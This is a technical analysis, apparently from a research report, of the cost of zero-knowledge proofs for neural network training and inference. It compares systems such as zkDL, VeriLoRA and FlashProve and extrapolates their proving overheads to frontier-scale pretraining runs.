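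Decision trees, which classify a record by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, have their own proof systems, such as ZKBoost. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that another system, Confidential-PROFITT, takes minutes to prove that a developer trained a tree under a fairness constraint. Training a tree mostly means sorting and counting records to find the best question at each branch. It involves no layers of matrix products and no backward pass, so these times are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to prove the training of a neural network.

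### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

In low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), the small add-on is a correction to some of the fixed model's matrices. Where a layer used to compute $XW$, it now computes

$$XW + XAB,$$

where $W$ stays fixed and only $A$ and $B$ change. If $W$ is a square matrix of side 4,096 and the rank is 8, then $A$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $B$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, against 16.8 million in $W$.

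This removes a good deal of the prover's work. Of the three large matrix products per layer in full training, LoRA still needs $XW$ and also $GW^{\top}$, where $G$ is the error arriving from the layer above, since the error has to travel down to the corrections in earlier layers. But the third, $X^{\top}G$, is the gradient of $W$, and nobody needs the gradient of a matrix that will not change. The prover replaces it with the gradients of $A$ and $B$,

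$$D_A = X^{\top}(GB^{\top}), \qquad D_B = (XA)^{\top}G,$$

which take far less computation. It also has no gradients of the base weights to commit to, no optimiser values to carry forward for them, and no update of them to prove.

The number of weights in the base model is therefore a poor measure of how much training the proof covers. A common choice is to add rank-8 corrections to two matrices in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-weight model. The training then changes 4.2 million weights, fewer than in *zkDL*'s image classifier. The proof also starts from the finished base model and does not cover the training that produced it.

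Liao and colleagues built VeriLoRA, earlier called zkLoRA, and tested it on six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving each step took 122 to 249 seconds with a single text at a time. Lookups account for a good part of this time. Softmax inputs span too wide a range for one table, so the prover cuts each input into five pieces and looks up each piece in its own table of 65,536 rows.

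The paper reports a further 156 to 554 seconds for commitments, but it is not clear how often a developer would have to repeat them. Liao and colleagues describe the timed commitments as covering intermediate values, which change at every step, whereas commitments to the base weights are needed only once. If so, one step of the slowest model takes 803 seconds, more than 13 minutes.

The later measurements by Xia and colleagues are easier to interpret because the team counted commitments to intermediate values as part of the step and timed the one-off setup separately. For texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), a step took 253 seconds on the 7-billion-weight model and 327 seconds on the 13-billion-weight one. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so this more careful measurement is not an independent replication.

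In their results, proving time also grows more slowly than the length of the text. On the smaller model, a step took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 76 seconds for 512. Going from 64 to 2,048 tokens makes the text 32 times longer but multiplies the proving time by only 6.7. This is partly because some of the work depends only on the model. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds at every length, while opening the commitments to intermediate values grows from 6 seconds to 55. Tests on short texts therefore overstate the proving time per token for longer texts, and tests on small batches would similarly overstate it for larger batches.

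Batch size also affects how much easier LoRA is to prove than full training. With one short text per step, committing to the billions of new gradients in full training would take much of the prover's time. In pretraining, where a batch can contain millions of tokens, the prover would make those commitments once per batch, so the work on each token would account for more of the total. LoRA's advantage on commitments would shrink, though it would still avoid one of the three large matrix products.

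Liao and colleagues reported checking times of 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, but Xia and colleagues measured 40 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model and 47 for the other, at 2,048 tokens. The larger model's step also used up to 56 gigabytes of memory, so it could not have run on the 40-gigabyte version of the same GPU.

The other fine-tuning system, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reports much better times, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, with corrections of rank 8 and 16. It also proves the updates of AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and folds all the steps into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that can be checked in under 200 milliseconds. If these numbers hold for a model of 7 billion weights, this is the best result in the field.

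But Xia and colleagues list the size of this prover's base model as not reported, which makes its times hard to use. They also list two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs for it, so a step takes between 34 and 125 GPU-seconds, compared with 253 for VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-weight model. The prover could be up to seven times as efficient as VeriLoRA, or its model could simply be smaller. Xia and colleagues ran six provers themselves, but not this one.

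*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* measures how much quality the model loses when training is adapted to make it provable, a measurement the other systems lack. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 3%, and scores on text-generation benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points. The losses come from fixed-point arithmetic and simplified versions of functions such as softmax. They are small enough for many uses, but they were measured on short runs that adjust a small part of an already trained model. Rounding errors might build up differently over a full pretraining run.

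### The systems side by side

| System | Model | Examples per step | Proving time per step | Proof size | Checking time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 weights | 1,024 records | 16 s on one CPU thread, without the offline phase | Under 350 MB for the run | 27 s for the run, without the offline phase | A whole run of 256 steps |
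| *zkDL* | Eight-layer image network, 10 million weights | 64 images | 0.86 s on an A100, in a stack of 1,024 steps (6.2 s for one step alone) | 9 MB for the stack, with commitments | 0.19 s per step | 1,024 steps |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11 image network, 10 million weights | 16 images | 15 min | 1.63 MB for any number of steps | 0.13 s for any number of steps | All steps up to the current one |
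| VeriDP, published figures in Xia and colleagues | Networks of up to 11.2 million weights | Varies | 0.34–8.5 s per example on one CPU core | Under 4 kB in the re-run | Under 1 ms in the re-run | Single steps of private training |
| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | LoRA on models of 3–13 billion weights | One text | 122–249 s on an A100, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s | Single steps |
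| VeriLoRA, re-run by Xia and colleagues | LoRA on models of 7 and 13 billion weights | One text of 2,048 tokens | 253 s and 327 s on an A100 | Not measured | 40 s and 47 s | Single steps |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, size of base model not reported | Texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 s on two to four GPUs | 4–6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 s for the run | A whole run |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the systems differ in hardware, batch size, the fields they calculate in, how they round numbers and their security level. Garg and colleagues chose settings for 115 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about $2^{115}$ operations, while *zkDL* uses a curve rated at 128 bits. Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with three commitment schemes, one of which also used a smaller field, and the proving time ranged from 9.3 to 14.2 seconds.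 This suggests that such choices have a modest effect compared with the gaps in the table.

Some of the rows are easier to compare by proven throughput. On an A100, *zkDL* certifies about 4 billion training FLOP per second. VeriLoRA, by Xia and colleagues' timings, certifies 200 to 300 billion on the same type of GPU, at least 50 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the shapes of the matrices rather than from a better prover. The extra work per multiplication, $1/m+1/d+1/n$, is 1/57 of an operation for *zkDL* and about 1/1,000 for a 7-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens and layers 4,096 wide, or 18 times less. That leaves a factor of about three for everything else, including the gradients that LoRA avoids. The logistic regression prover certifies only about 250,000 FLOP per second, but it runs on a single CPU thread, and its model has no large matrix products.

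In several of these systems, the verifier would finish sooner by repeating the training. Checking the logistic regression proof takes about 27 seconds, while the training takes one second. VeriLoRA's verifier needs 40 seconds for a step that a GPU can run in less than a second, and *zkDL*'s needs 0.19 seconds for a step that takes a few milliseconds at most. These proofs keep the data and weights secret, which repeating the training would not, but they don't save the verifier any computation. Only Kaizen and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which combine their steps into one short proof, keep the data and weights secret and also let the verifier check a long run with little computation.

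### Pretraining a language model

None of these systems has proved the pretraining of a language model, even a very small one. The 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues lists only two systems that prove each update of a language model, VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, and both start from a pretrained model. The closest work is Li and Fan's on recurrent networks.

For small models, the amount of computation does not explain this absence. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, has 124 million weights. Training a model of that size on 2.5 billion tokens, about twenty per weight, takes roughly $1.9\times10^{18}$ FLOP. At VeriLoRA's throughput on the 7-billion-weight model, proving this training would take a single A100 about 98 days. The smallest GPT-2's layers are only 768 wide, which would make the proof perhaps three or four times less efficient, so 300 to 400 GPU-days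 is a more realistic guess. A well-funded laboratory could spread that over a few hundred GPUs and finish within days.

That estimate assumes software that does not yet appear in any of these papers. zkDL updates every weight, but in a simple image network with plain gradient descent. VeriLoRA handles the layers of a modern language model, but only for fine-tuning and only one step at a time. Kaizen joins the steps of a run into one proof and takes 15 minutes per step. Proving the pretraining of even a small GPT-2 would require combining these features in one prover, adding an optimiser such as Adam for every weight, and showing that the model still learns well in fixed-point arithmetic.

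## How far are these provers from a frontier pretraining run?

The compute of a pretraining run is close to six FLOP per weight per token:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass has twice as many matrix products and adds four more FLOP. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter more as texts get longer.

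Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, citing Meta's own report, put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at about $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,384 H100 GPUs. For a model with 405 billion weights, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. If each batch held 16 million tokens, the run took about a million steps of $3.9\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Each step took ten billion times as much computation as a training step of *zkDL*'s image classifier.

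An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit formats, and a well-run training job gets roughly 40% of that, or $4\times10^{14}$. At this speed the Llama run takes 3,000 GPU-years, or a little over two months on 16,384 GPUs.

Meta released that model in 2024, and other developers have since used much more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so the largest runs of 2026 could be bigger by an unknown amount. Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the leading runs would reach $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP within a year of Grok 4.

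### From FLOP to GPU-years

Without a proof, a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}} = 1.25\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \approx 40{,}000\ \text{GPU-years},$$

or about five months on 100,000 H100s. To estimate the proving time, divide the same total by a prover's proven throughput instead.

For *zkDL*, the layer sizes give the throughput directly. Its network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 10 outputs, so it has

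$$3{,}072\times1{,}024 + 7\times1{,}024^2 + 1{,}024\times10 \approx 10.5\ \text{million weights}.$$

With 64 images, the forward pass takes $1.34\times10^9$ FLOP, and computing the weight gradients takes the same number. Passing the error back takes $0.94\times10^9$, because it stops before the first layer. The prover certifies the total of $3.6\times10^9$ FLOP in 0.86 seconds, a rate of $4.2\times10^9$ FLOP per second. At that rate, the frontier run would take 3.8 billion A100-years to prove.

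The fine-tuning results look better. VeriLoRA needs four FLOP per weight per token because it skips the gradients of the fixed weights, so a step on 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens takes about $5.7\times10^{13}$ FLOP. Xia and colleagues report a time of 253 seconds, which means the prover certifies $2.3\times10^{11}$ FLOP per second. At that rate, the frontier run would take about 70 million A100-years. The commonly reported thousandfold overhead gives a similar estimate of 40 million H100-years.

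Kaizen is harder to convert. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which proposes checking training by repeating it, notes that Abbaszadeh and colleagues give no architectural details for their simplified VGG-11. The usual version for small images has about 9 million weights, which fits their description, and does 153 million multiply-adds per image in the forward pass. A training step on 16 images then takes $1.5\times10^{10}$ FLOP. At 15 minutes per step, Kaizen certifies about 16 million FLOP per second, and at that rate the frontier run would take about a trillion machine-years. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because a convolutional network with the same number of weights can need several times more or less arithmetic.

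All these provers work in fixed point. For floating-point proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 90 constraints per multiply-add and a million constraints per second on a GPU, so one GPU would certify about 11,000 multiply-adds, or 22,000 FLOP, per second. They estimate that a complete proof of one Llama step on a microbatch of 2,048 tokens (the part of a batch that one group of chips processes at a time) would need $5.5\times10^{18}$ constraints. Their assumptions imply fewer. The step takes $6\times405\times10^9\times2{,}048$, or $5\times10^{15}$, FLOP, which is half as many multiply-adds and so about $2.2\times10^{17}$ constraints. Even with this lower count, one GPU would need 7,000 years to certify about 12 seconds of training on one H100.

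| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP per second per machine | Llama 3.1 405B ($3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP) | Run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a proof, H100 | $4\times10^{14}$ | 3,000 GPU-years | 40,000 GPU-years |
| Overhead factor of 1,000, H100 | $4\times10^{11}$ | 3 million | 40 million |
| VeriLoRA, timed by Xia and colleagues, A100 | $2.3\times10^{11}$ | 5 million | 70 million |
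| *zkDL*, A100 | $4.2\times10^{9}$ | 290 million | 3.8 billion |
| Kaizen, assuming the usual small VGG-11 | $1.6\times10^{7}$ | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Every floating-point operation, assumed speeds | $2.2\times10^{4}$ | 54 trillion | 700 trillion |

At an overhead factor of 1,000, a million GPUs would need 40 years to prove the larger run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour, at which the training would cost about $700 million and the proof about $700 billion. Smaller regulated runs are also impractical to prove. A model at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes 800 GPU-years to train and would take 800,000 GPU-years to prove.

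A developer running 100,000 A100s for a year could prove about $7\times10^{23}$ FLOP at VeriLoRA's throughput. That is roughly twice the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. So if the missing software existed, the largest developers could perhaps prove the training of a language model of that generation, at enormous expense.

### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote a much higher factor, about 500,000, as an overhead on training. It comes from an estimate by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At that overhead, proving the frontier run would take 20 billion GPU-years.

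But the estimate is about inference. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues take a published result for zkLLM, a prover that needs 803 seconds on an A100 for one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model. They count this as one token per 803 seconds. An ordinary benchmark of the same model on the same type of GPU gives 668 tokens per second, and

$$803 \times 668 \approx 536{,}000.$$

The weak point in this comparison is its assumption that the 803 seconds cover one token. According to Xia and colleagues, they cover a prompt of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, which makes the overhead a factor of about 260.

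That number is too low for training because the benchmark uses the GPU inefficiently. At 668 tokens per second, the model uses only about 6% of the A100's peak arithmetic throughput, as often happens when a model generates text one token at a time. In training, the GPU processes all the tokens of a text together. At 40% of peak, it could run the forward pass over 2,048 tokens in about 0.43 seconds, so the 803 seconds of proving would take about 1,900 times as long as the computation itself.

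The one-token count makes no sense for pretraining, although it does for a user who wants a fresh proof for every word a model writes, because an older prover would have to start again from the whole text each time. Baker and colleagues present the number only as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and their conclusion that the overhead is enormous also holds at 1,900. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on it to claim an improvement of about five orders of magnitude. Against 1,900, their projected overhead of 2 to 10% would be an improvement of about three orders of magnitude, even if one accepts the comparison between recording a run and proving it.

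### Why other published factors disagree

The choice of baseline can change the overhead factor more than any difference between proof systems, and Kaizen is the clearest example. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that its method trains and audits VGG-11 in 6 seconds per step and is 220 times more efficient than Kaizen. That ratio fits the 22 minutes per step that Abbaszadeh and colleagues gave for Kaizen in the first version of their paper. With the later figure of 15 minutes, the ratio falls to 150.

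The 6 seconds include the work of auditing, so neither ratio is an overhead factor. An A100 at 40% of its peak would do the same arithmetic in about 0.12 milliseconds, which would put Kaizen's overhead factor above 7 million. A real GPU would probably take several milliseconds, because on such a small job it spends most of its time starting operations. At 10 milliseconds, the overhead factor would be 90,000. If the prover ran on a CPU, part of this gap comes from the difference in hardware.

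*zkDL* has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its step of $3.6\times10^9$ FLOP would take 29 microseconds on a fully busy A100, which gives an overhead factor of 30,000. If the step actually takes 1 millisecond, the factor is 860. The larger factor applies to a frontier run, because frontier developers keep their GPUs busy. The smaller one is better for estimating how long a small developer would wait.

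The shape of the model matters almost as much, since wide layers and large batches lower the factor. The matrix products in *zkDL*'s hidden layers involve 29 times as many values per multiplication as the Llama product of 2,048 by 16,384 by 16,384. A factor measured on a small network is therefore likely to be too high for a large one.

Provers also certify different things. zkLLM covers only a forward pass, VeriLoRA skips the gradients of the fixed weights, zkDL covers every weight, and Kaizen adds the work of joining its steps into one proof. Differences in implementation can affect proving time more than this extra work does. For 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove the forward pass, while Xia and colleagues measured 327 seconds for VeriLoRA to prove the forward and backward passes together. VeriLoRA was about five times as efficient per FLOP, and the difference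 in what the two provers certify does not explain that gap.

Finally, few researchers can check one another's numbers. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen and two other comparison systems have no public implementation, so it takes their costs from the original papers and marks them as estimates. It calculates its own proving times by benchmarking separate operations, scaling the results to the number of operations in each model, and adding them up. It lists the time for commitments separately. This method can easily miss the time a complete prover spends moving data between operations.

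### Memory and parallel proving

An estimate in GPU-years assumes that each GPU has enough memory to prove its share of the work. Xia and colleagues found that memory capacity limits what a prover can handle before data movement limits its speed. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 wide, while a typical 7-billion-weight model has 32 layers, each 4,096 wide, so a text of the same length produces about 16 times as many values. A fine-tuning step that allocates 2.9 terabytes on the smaller model would allocate about 46 terabytes on Llama for a single text, and a batch contains thousands of texts.

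Processing one layer at a time only partly solves the memory problem. VeriLoRA needed 56 gigabytes for a 13-billion-weight model, whose layers are usually 5,120 wide. If memory grows in proportion to width, one Llama layer needs about 180 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. The prover would have to divide each layer among several GPUs, or cut the text into pieces, and then spend time exchanging data, and a factor measured on one GPU doesn't include that time.

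Although the proof would take 40 million GPU-years of computation, parallel proving can greatly shorten the wait. Once training has produced the weights, different machines can prove different steps at the same time. At an overhead factor of 1,000, a developer with 100,000 training GPUs would need another 100 million to finish the proof in the time that training took.

Proving steps in parallel requires the weights from earlier steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B at 810 gigabytes, so snapshots of a million steps would fill 810 petabytes, not counting Adam's running averages. A developer could instead save snapshots occasionally and repeat the steps in between, if the GPUs give exactly the same results the second time. Repeating every step once takes as much compute as one extra training run, which would add only 0.1% to a proof that takes as much compute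 as a thousand training runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models, low precision and reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, an open model, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. The $6ND$ rule still works if $N$ is the number of active weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the computation needed for a proof to scale with the active computation too.

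The overhead factor would still probably be higher than for a dense model, because the experts are narrow. Kimi K2's expert matrices are 7,168 by 2,048. Even with a very large batch, the prover handles about one value for every 1,600 multiplications in these matrices, compared with one for every 8,200 in a square Llama matrix. It must also prove that the router picked the experts with the highest scores. This takes many comparisons, which are awkward in a finite field.

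Switching to 8-bit training could double the overhead factor without making the proof take any longer. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, while a prover that computes with 256-bit field elements gains little or nothing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that training with 8-bit integers and exact 32-bit sums would remove the rounding differences that defeat Freivalds' check on GPUs. However, they know of no frontier model pretrained entirely this way, and developers are moving toward 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, where the problem remains.

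The calculation fails worst for reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore include the model's own output, which no developer can commit to before the run. A complete proof would have to show that the current model generated each answer from a committed random seed, that the scoring was correct, and that the update followed from the answers and their scores.

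Proving that the model wrote an answer may take less work than expected, because once the answer exists, the prover can run the whole text through the model in one pass and check every token against the seed. The work needed to prove the scoring is harder to predict. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with rewards that follow fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. But proving that result means proving the execution of arbitrary software, and the time this would take can't be estimated from the model's FLOP count. If a separate trained model gives the scores, the developer might also have to prove how it trained that model.

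### How far to trust an extrapolation from ten million weights

The largest stack of steps that *zkDL* proves covers about $3.7\times10^{12}$ FLOP, so the frontier run is more than $10^{14}$ times larger. The length of the run adds little uncertainty to an extrapolation across that gap, because the work of proving steps of the same size grows almost in proportion to their number, and *zkDL*'s time per step stays almost flat from 16 steps to 1,024. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the size and type of the model.

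Considering size alone, the extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. If *zkDL*'s prover spent the same time per value on matrices shaped like Llama's, its throughput would rise 29-fold and the extrapolated 3.8 billion GPU-years would fall to about 130 million. Larger microbatches would spread the work on weights and gradients over more tokens, which could cut the total by another factor of five, to 26 million. VeriLoRA's measured throughput is more than 50 times *zkDL*'s on the same type of GPU, which supports a lower estimate.

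Other differences raise the estimate again. *zkDL*'s network has no attention. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has 128 attention heads, a text of 2,048 tokens produces up to 262,144 attention scores per token in every layer, almost as many as all the layer's other values combined. A text of 8,192 tokens produces up to about a million per token. Softmax and Adam also take more work to prove than ReLU and plain gradient descent. Nobody has measured how a training prover performs across thousands of GPUs. If a frontier model needed numbers with more bits to train well in fixed point, every part of the proof would take longer.

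Based on these effects, I estimate that a complete fixed-point proof of a $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run would take between tens of millions and a few billion GPU-years with current methods.

The low end is the estimate if large matrices help as much as the arithmetic implies, and the high end is the estimate if they hardly help at all. Even if the low end is a hundred times too high, the proof would still take several hundred thousand GPU-years, as much compute as several more training runs.

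## Can faster proof systems and hardware close the gap?

The estimate of tens of millions to a few billion GPU-years assumes today's training provers, which are new software running on chips designed for other work. These provers could clearly be faster. An A100 could write the 2.9 terabytes that VeriLoRA allocates for one 7-billion-weight fine-tuning step in about two seconds, but the proof takes 253 seconds. It is less clear whether engineering can reduce the GPU time by a factor of thousands while the proof still covers every step.

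### Where provers spend their time

Xia and colleagues measured how long six provers spent on tasks such as generating the witness, looking up values in tables, making commitments and opening them. The task that takes the most time depends on the prover and often on the length of the text.

| Prover | What it proved | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | Openings 46.7%, witness 3.6% |
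| VeriLoRA | The same with 2,048 tokens | Openings 26.1%, witness 16.0% |
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-weight model, 1,024 tokens | Openings 35.9%, witness about 32% |
| zkLLM | The same with 2,048 tokens | Witness 44.0%, openings 25.5% |
| DeepProve | Inference on a GPU, 270 million weights | Sumcheck and lookups together 45–63%, commitments 18–25%, openings 5–9% |
| Expander | One block of a language model | Sumcheck 80–85% |
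| ZKTorch | A small block without attention | Commitments 56.3% |

In VeriLoRA, lookups take another 27 to 39% at every length. The sixth prover, VeriDP, spends almost nothing on commitments.

VeriLoRA takes the same 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights for texts of 64 to 2,048 tokens. In sumcheck, the verifier's random numbers combine all the rows of the text into one, so the prover opens each weight matrix at a single point, and the work depends only on the size of the matrix. The activations have a row for every token, so opening them takes longer for longer texts.

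Faster arithmetic does not help when the GPU runs out of memory. VeriLoRA's step for a 13-billion-weight model needs 45 gigabytes at its peak, as measured by the prover, so it does not fit on a 40-gigabyte A100 but completes on the 80-gigabyte version. For a model of only 270 million weights, DeepProve needs 60 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

### Why a tenfold speed-up can barely change the total

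Suppose a new chip opens commitments ten times as fast. In the 253-second step, openings take 66 seconds. The chip saves 59 of these, and the step still takes 194 seconds, so the prover is only 1.3 times as fast. If the chip sped up only the openings of fixed weights, it would save about 10 seconds, a gain of 4%. In general, making a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of

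$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If a chip accelerates only 26% of a prover's work ($s=0.26$), the overall speedup stays below 1.36 times, however fast the chip is. To make a prover 1,000 times as fast, engineers would have to speed up at least 99.9% of its work.

In published systems, speeding up one part of a proof has sped up the whole proof by much less. According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, a system called Chimera runs the sumcheck part of a proof eight times as fast by keeping the data on the GPU, but the whole prover runs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. A design for reprogrammable chips makes one kind of commitment up to 264 times as fast, but a complete proof that uses it only 3.85 times as fast.

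Software changes can cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four plausible improvements to zkLLM, one after another, but the time to prove a layer only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. For example, keeping the program loaded between stages saved 2.3 seconds, but a supposedly better algorithm for adding elliptic-curve points took 1.3 seconds longer.

They also found that the code they were optimising accepted proofs made with altered weights, because this version did not tie the weight values to the claim. Fast times for a prover with this gap may not include all the work that the full claim requires.

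### Smaller numbers, tensor cores and custom chips

The arithmetic in zero-knowledge proofs runs only on a GPU's 32-bit integer units, according to a study summarised by Semiconductor Engineering. Smaller fields suit those units better than 256-bit fields do, but they still leave the tensor cores, the GPU's fast matrix circuits, idle.

TensorZKP, the prover that is 36 times as fast as a GPU baseline, runs field arithmetic on tensor cores by building it out of low-precision matrix products. BatchZK reports more than 259 times the throughput of earlier GPU systems, which it achieves by producing many proofs at once and keeping every part of the GPU busy. That approach could suit training, which consists of a million similar steps. But TensorZKP's evaluation included no neural network, and BatchZK's used a convolutional one, so neither result shows how much a prover for language models would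 gain.

Designers of custom chips report speedups of up to 2,756 times over CPUs, but that figure is for a chip that accelerates only sumcheck. In a survey by Xia and colleagues, the gains over GPU provers are between 5 and 46 times, and this comparison matters more because developers already own GPUs. Only three of the twenty accelerators they reviewed had been tried on neural networks. None was built around lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. Proof systems also change so quickly that a chip could be obsolete before it ships.

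Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips for verifying AI training to take six to ten years to reach regulators. Their estimate is for hardware that needs certification because an outsider must trust it. A chip that only speeds up a prover could arrive sooner because the verifier checks the proof and does not need to trust the machine that produced it.

### Changing the numbers that the model uses

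If a model ran in integers that the proof system could use directly, the GPU would produce the witness during training and the prover would not have to recompute it. Removing all witness generation would make zkLLM about 1.8 times as fast at 2,048 tokens, and VeriLoRA 1.2 times as fast. Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models, but whether such formats are accurate enough for training is an open question.

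A proof system could also tolerate rounding errors. Bitan and colleagues proposed a sumcheck for approximate calculations in 2025. With such a protocol, a prover could use the GPU's floating-point results instead of a fixed-point copy.

Tolerating small errors, however, lets a dishonest prover cheat. Suppose the true sum is 121, the prover claims 122, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1. The prover replaces the true polynomial $g(x)$ with $g(x)+(1-x)^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 122. In a finite field, the verifier would almost certainly detect the difference by checking a random $x$. But if the verifier picks an ordinary fraction between 0 and 1, the extra term is at most 0.1 for nearly a third of the choices, and for those the verifier accepts the false claim.

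A protocol can use more carefully chosen random points or repeat the check, but it has to control these errors through every round and every layer. The prover would still have to commit to the values, so a large part of the work would remain.

The gains from these routes do not simply multiply. For example, small fields and tensor cores both speed up the same arithmetic, and neither removes the need to commit to the witness.

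### Progress in proofs of inference

Proofs of inference give the best indication of how fast provers can become, because they already cover much larger models than proofs of training do. In January 2023, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues) compared six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. By November 2026, a prover could generate inference proofs for a language model with 400 billion weights.

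The last column of the table converts each reported speed into proven throughput, counting two FLOP per active weight per token.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | FLOP proven per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s per forward pass, apparently of 32 tokens | $4\times10^{8}$ |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | $7\times10^{8}$ |
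| zkLLM | Llama, 13 billion weights | One A100 | 803 s per 2,048 tokens | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| Attestable (vendor's claim) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 tokens per second | $3\times10^{12}$ |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion active weights | One H100 | 110 tokens per second | $4\times10^{12}$ |

Published speeds can be hard to reproduce. When Xia and colleagues ran the public version of zkLLM, they measured 47.8 seconds per layer, or 25.5 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model. That is nearly twice the time published for zkLLM on a model almost twice as large, although their setup differed in several ways.

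Attestable, an Israeli start-up founded in 2025 (CTech, *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*), claims a speed of 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens. The claim comes from an unreviewed post on the company's own blog, quoted at length in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The proof covers inference with the matrix products rounded to integers and the non-linear operations in floating point.

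Attestable calls these numbers "alpha results" and does not name its proof system or publish the details an outsider would need to assess its security. It had not released its code by November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

FlashProve is easier to examine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. The code is public, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main results. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads. The prover's overhead factor is 72 to 94 relative to vLLM, a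 widely used program for running language models.

That baseline is also reasonable for training. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing prompts, which a GPU handles many tokens at a time, as it does in training. Comparing FlashProve's throughput with that of an H100 training at $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second gives a similar factor of about 107.

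On the same model, an earlier prover called VerInf took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times as fast, if the hardware was comparable. Its throughput is also nearly 60 times that of zkLLM, though a newer GPU accounts for part of the difference.

FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens. It proves an integer version of the model with 4-bit weights, which can give different answers from the usual floating-point version. In a test Ticong reports, none of 192 replies from floating-point inference matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

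### What training adds

Inference provers save a lot of work by committing to the weights once and reusing that commitment. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to make its commitment and uses it for about 16 million requests, which averages 0.15 milliseconds per request. This isn't possible in pretraining because the weights keep changing.

With large batches, making a new commitment at every step would add little to the proving time. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need about 40 hours to prove the forward pass for a batch of 16 million tokens, and the 39-minute commitment would add less than 2%. With only 2,048 tokens per step, proving the forward pass would take 19 seconds, and the commitment would take 126 times as long. A training prover would also have to commit to the gradients and to Adam's running averages.

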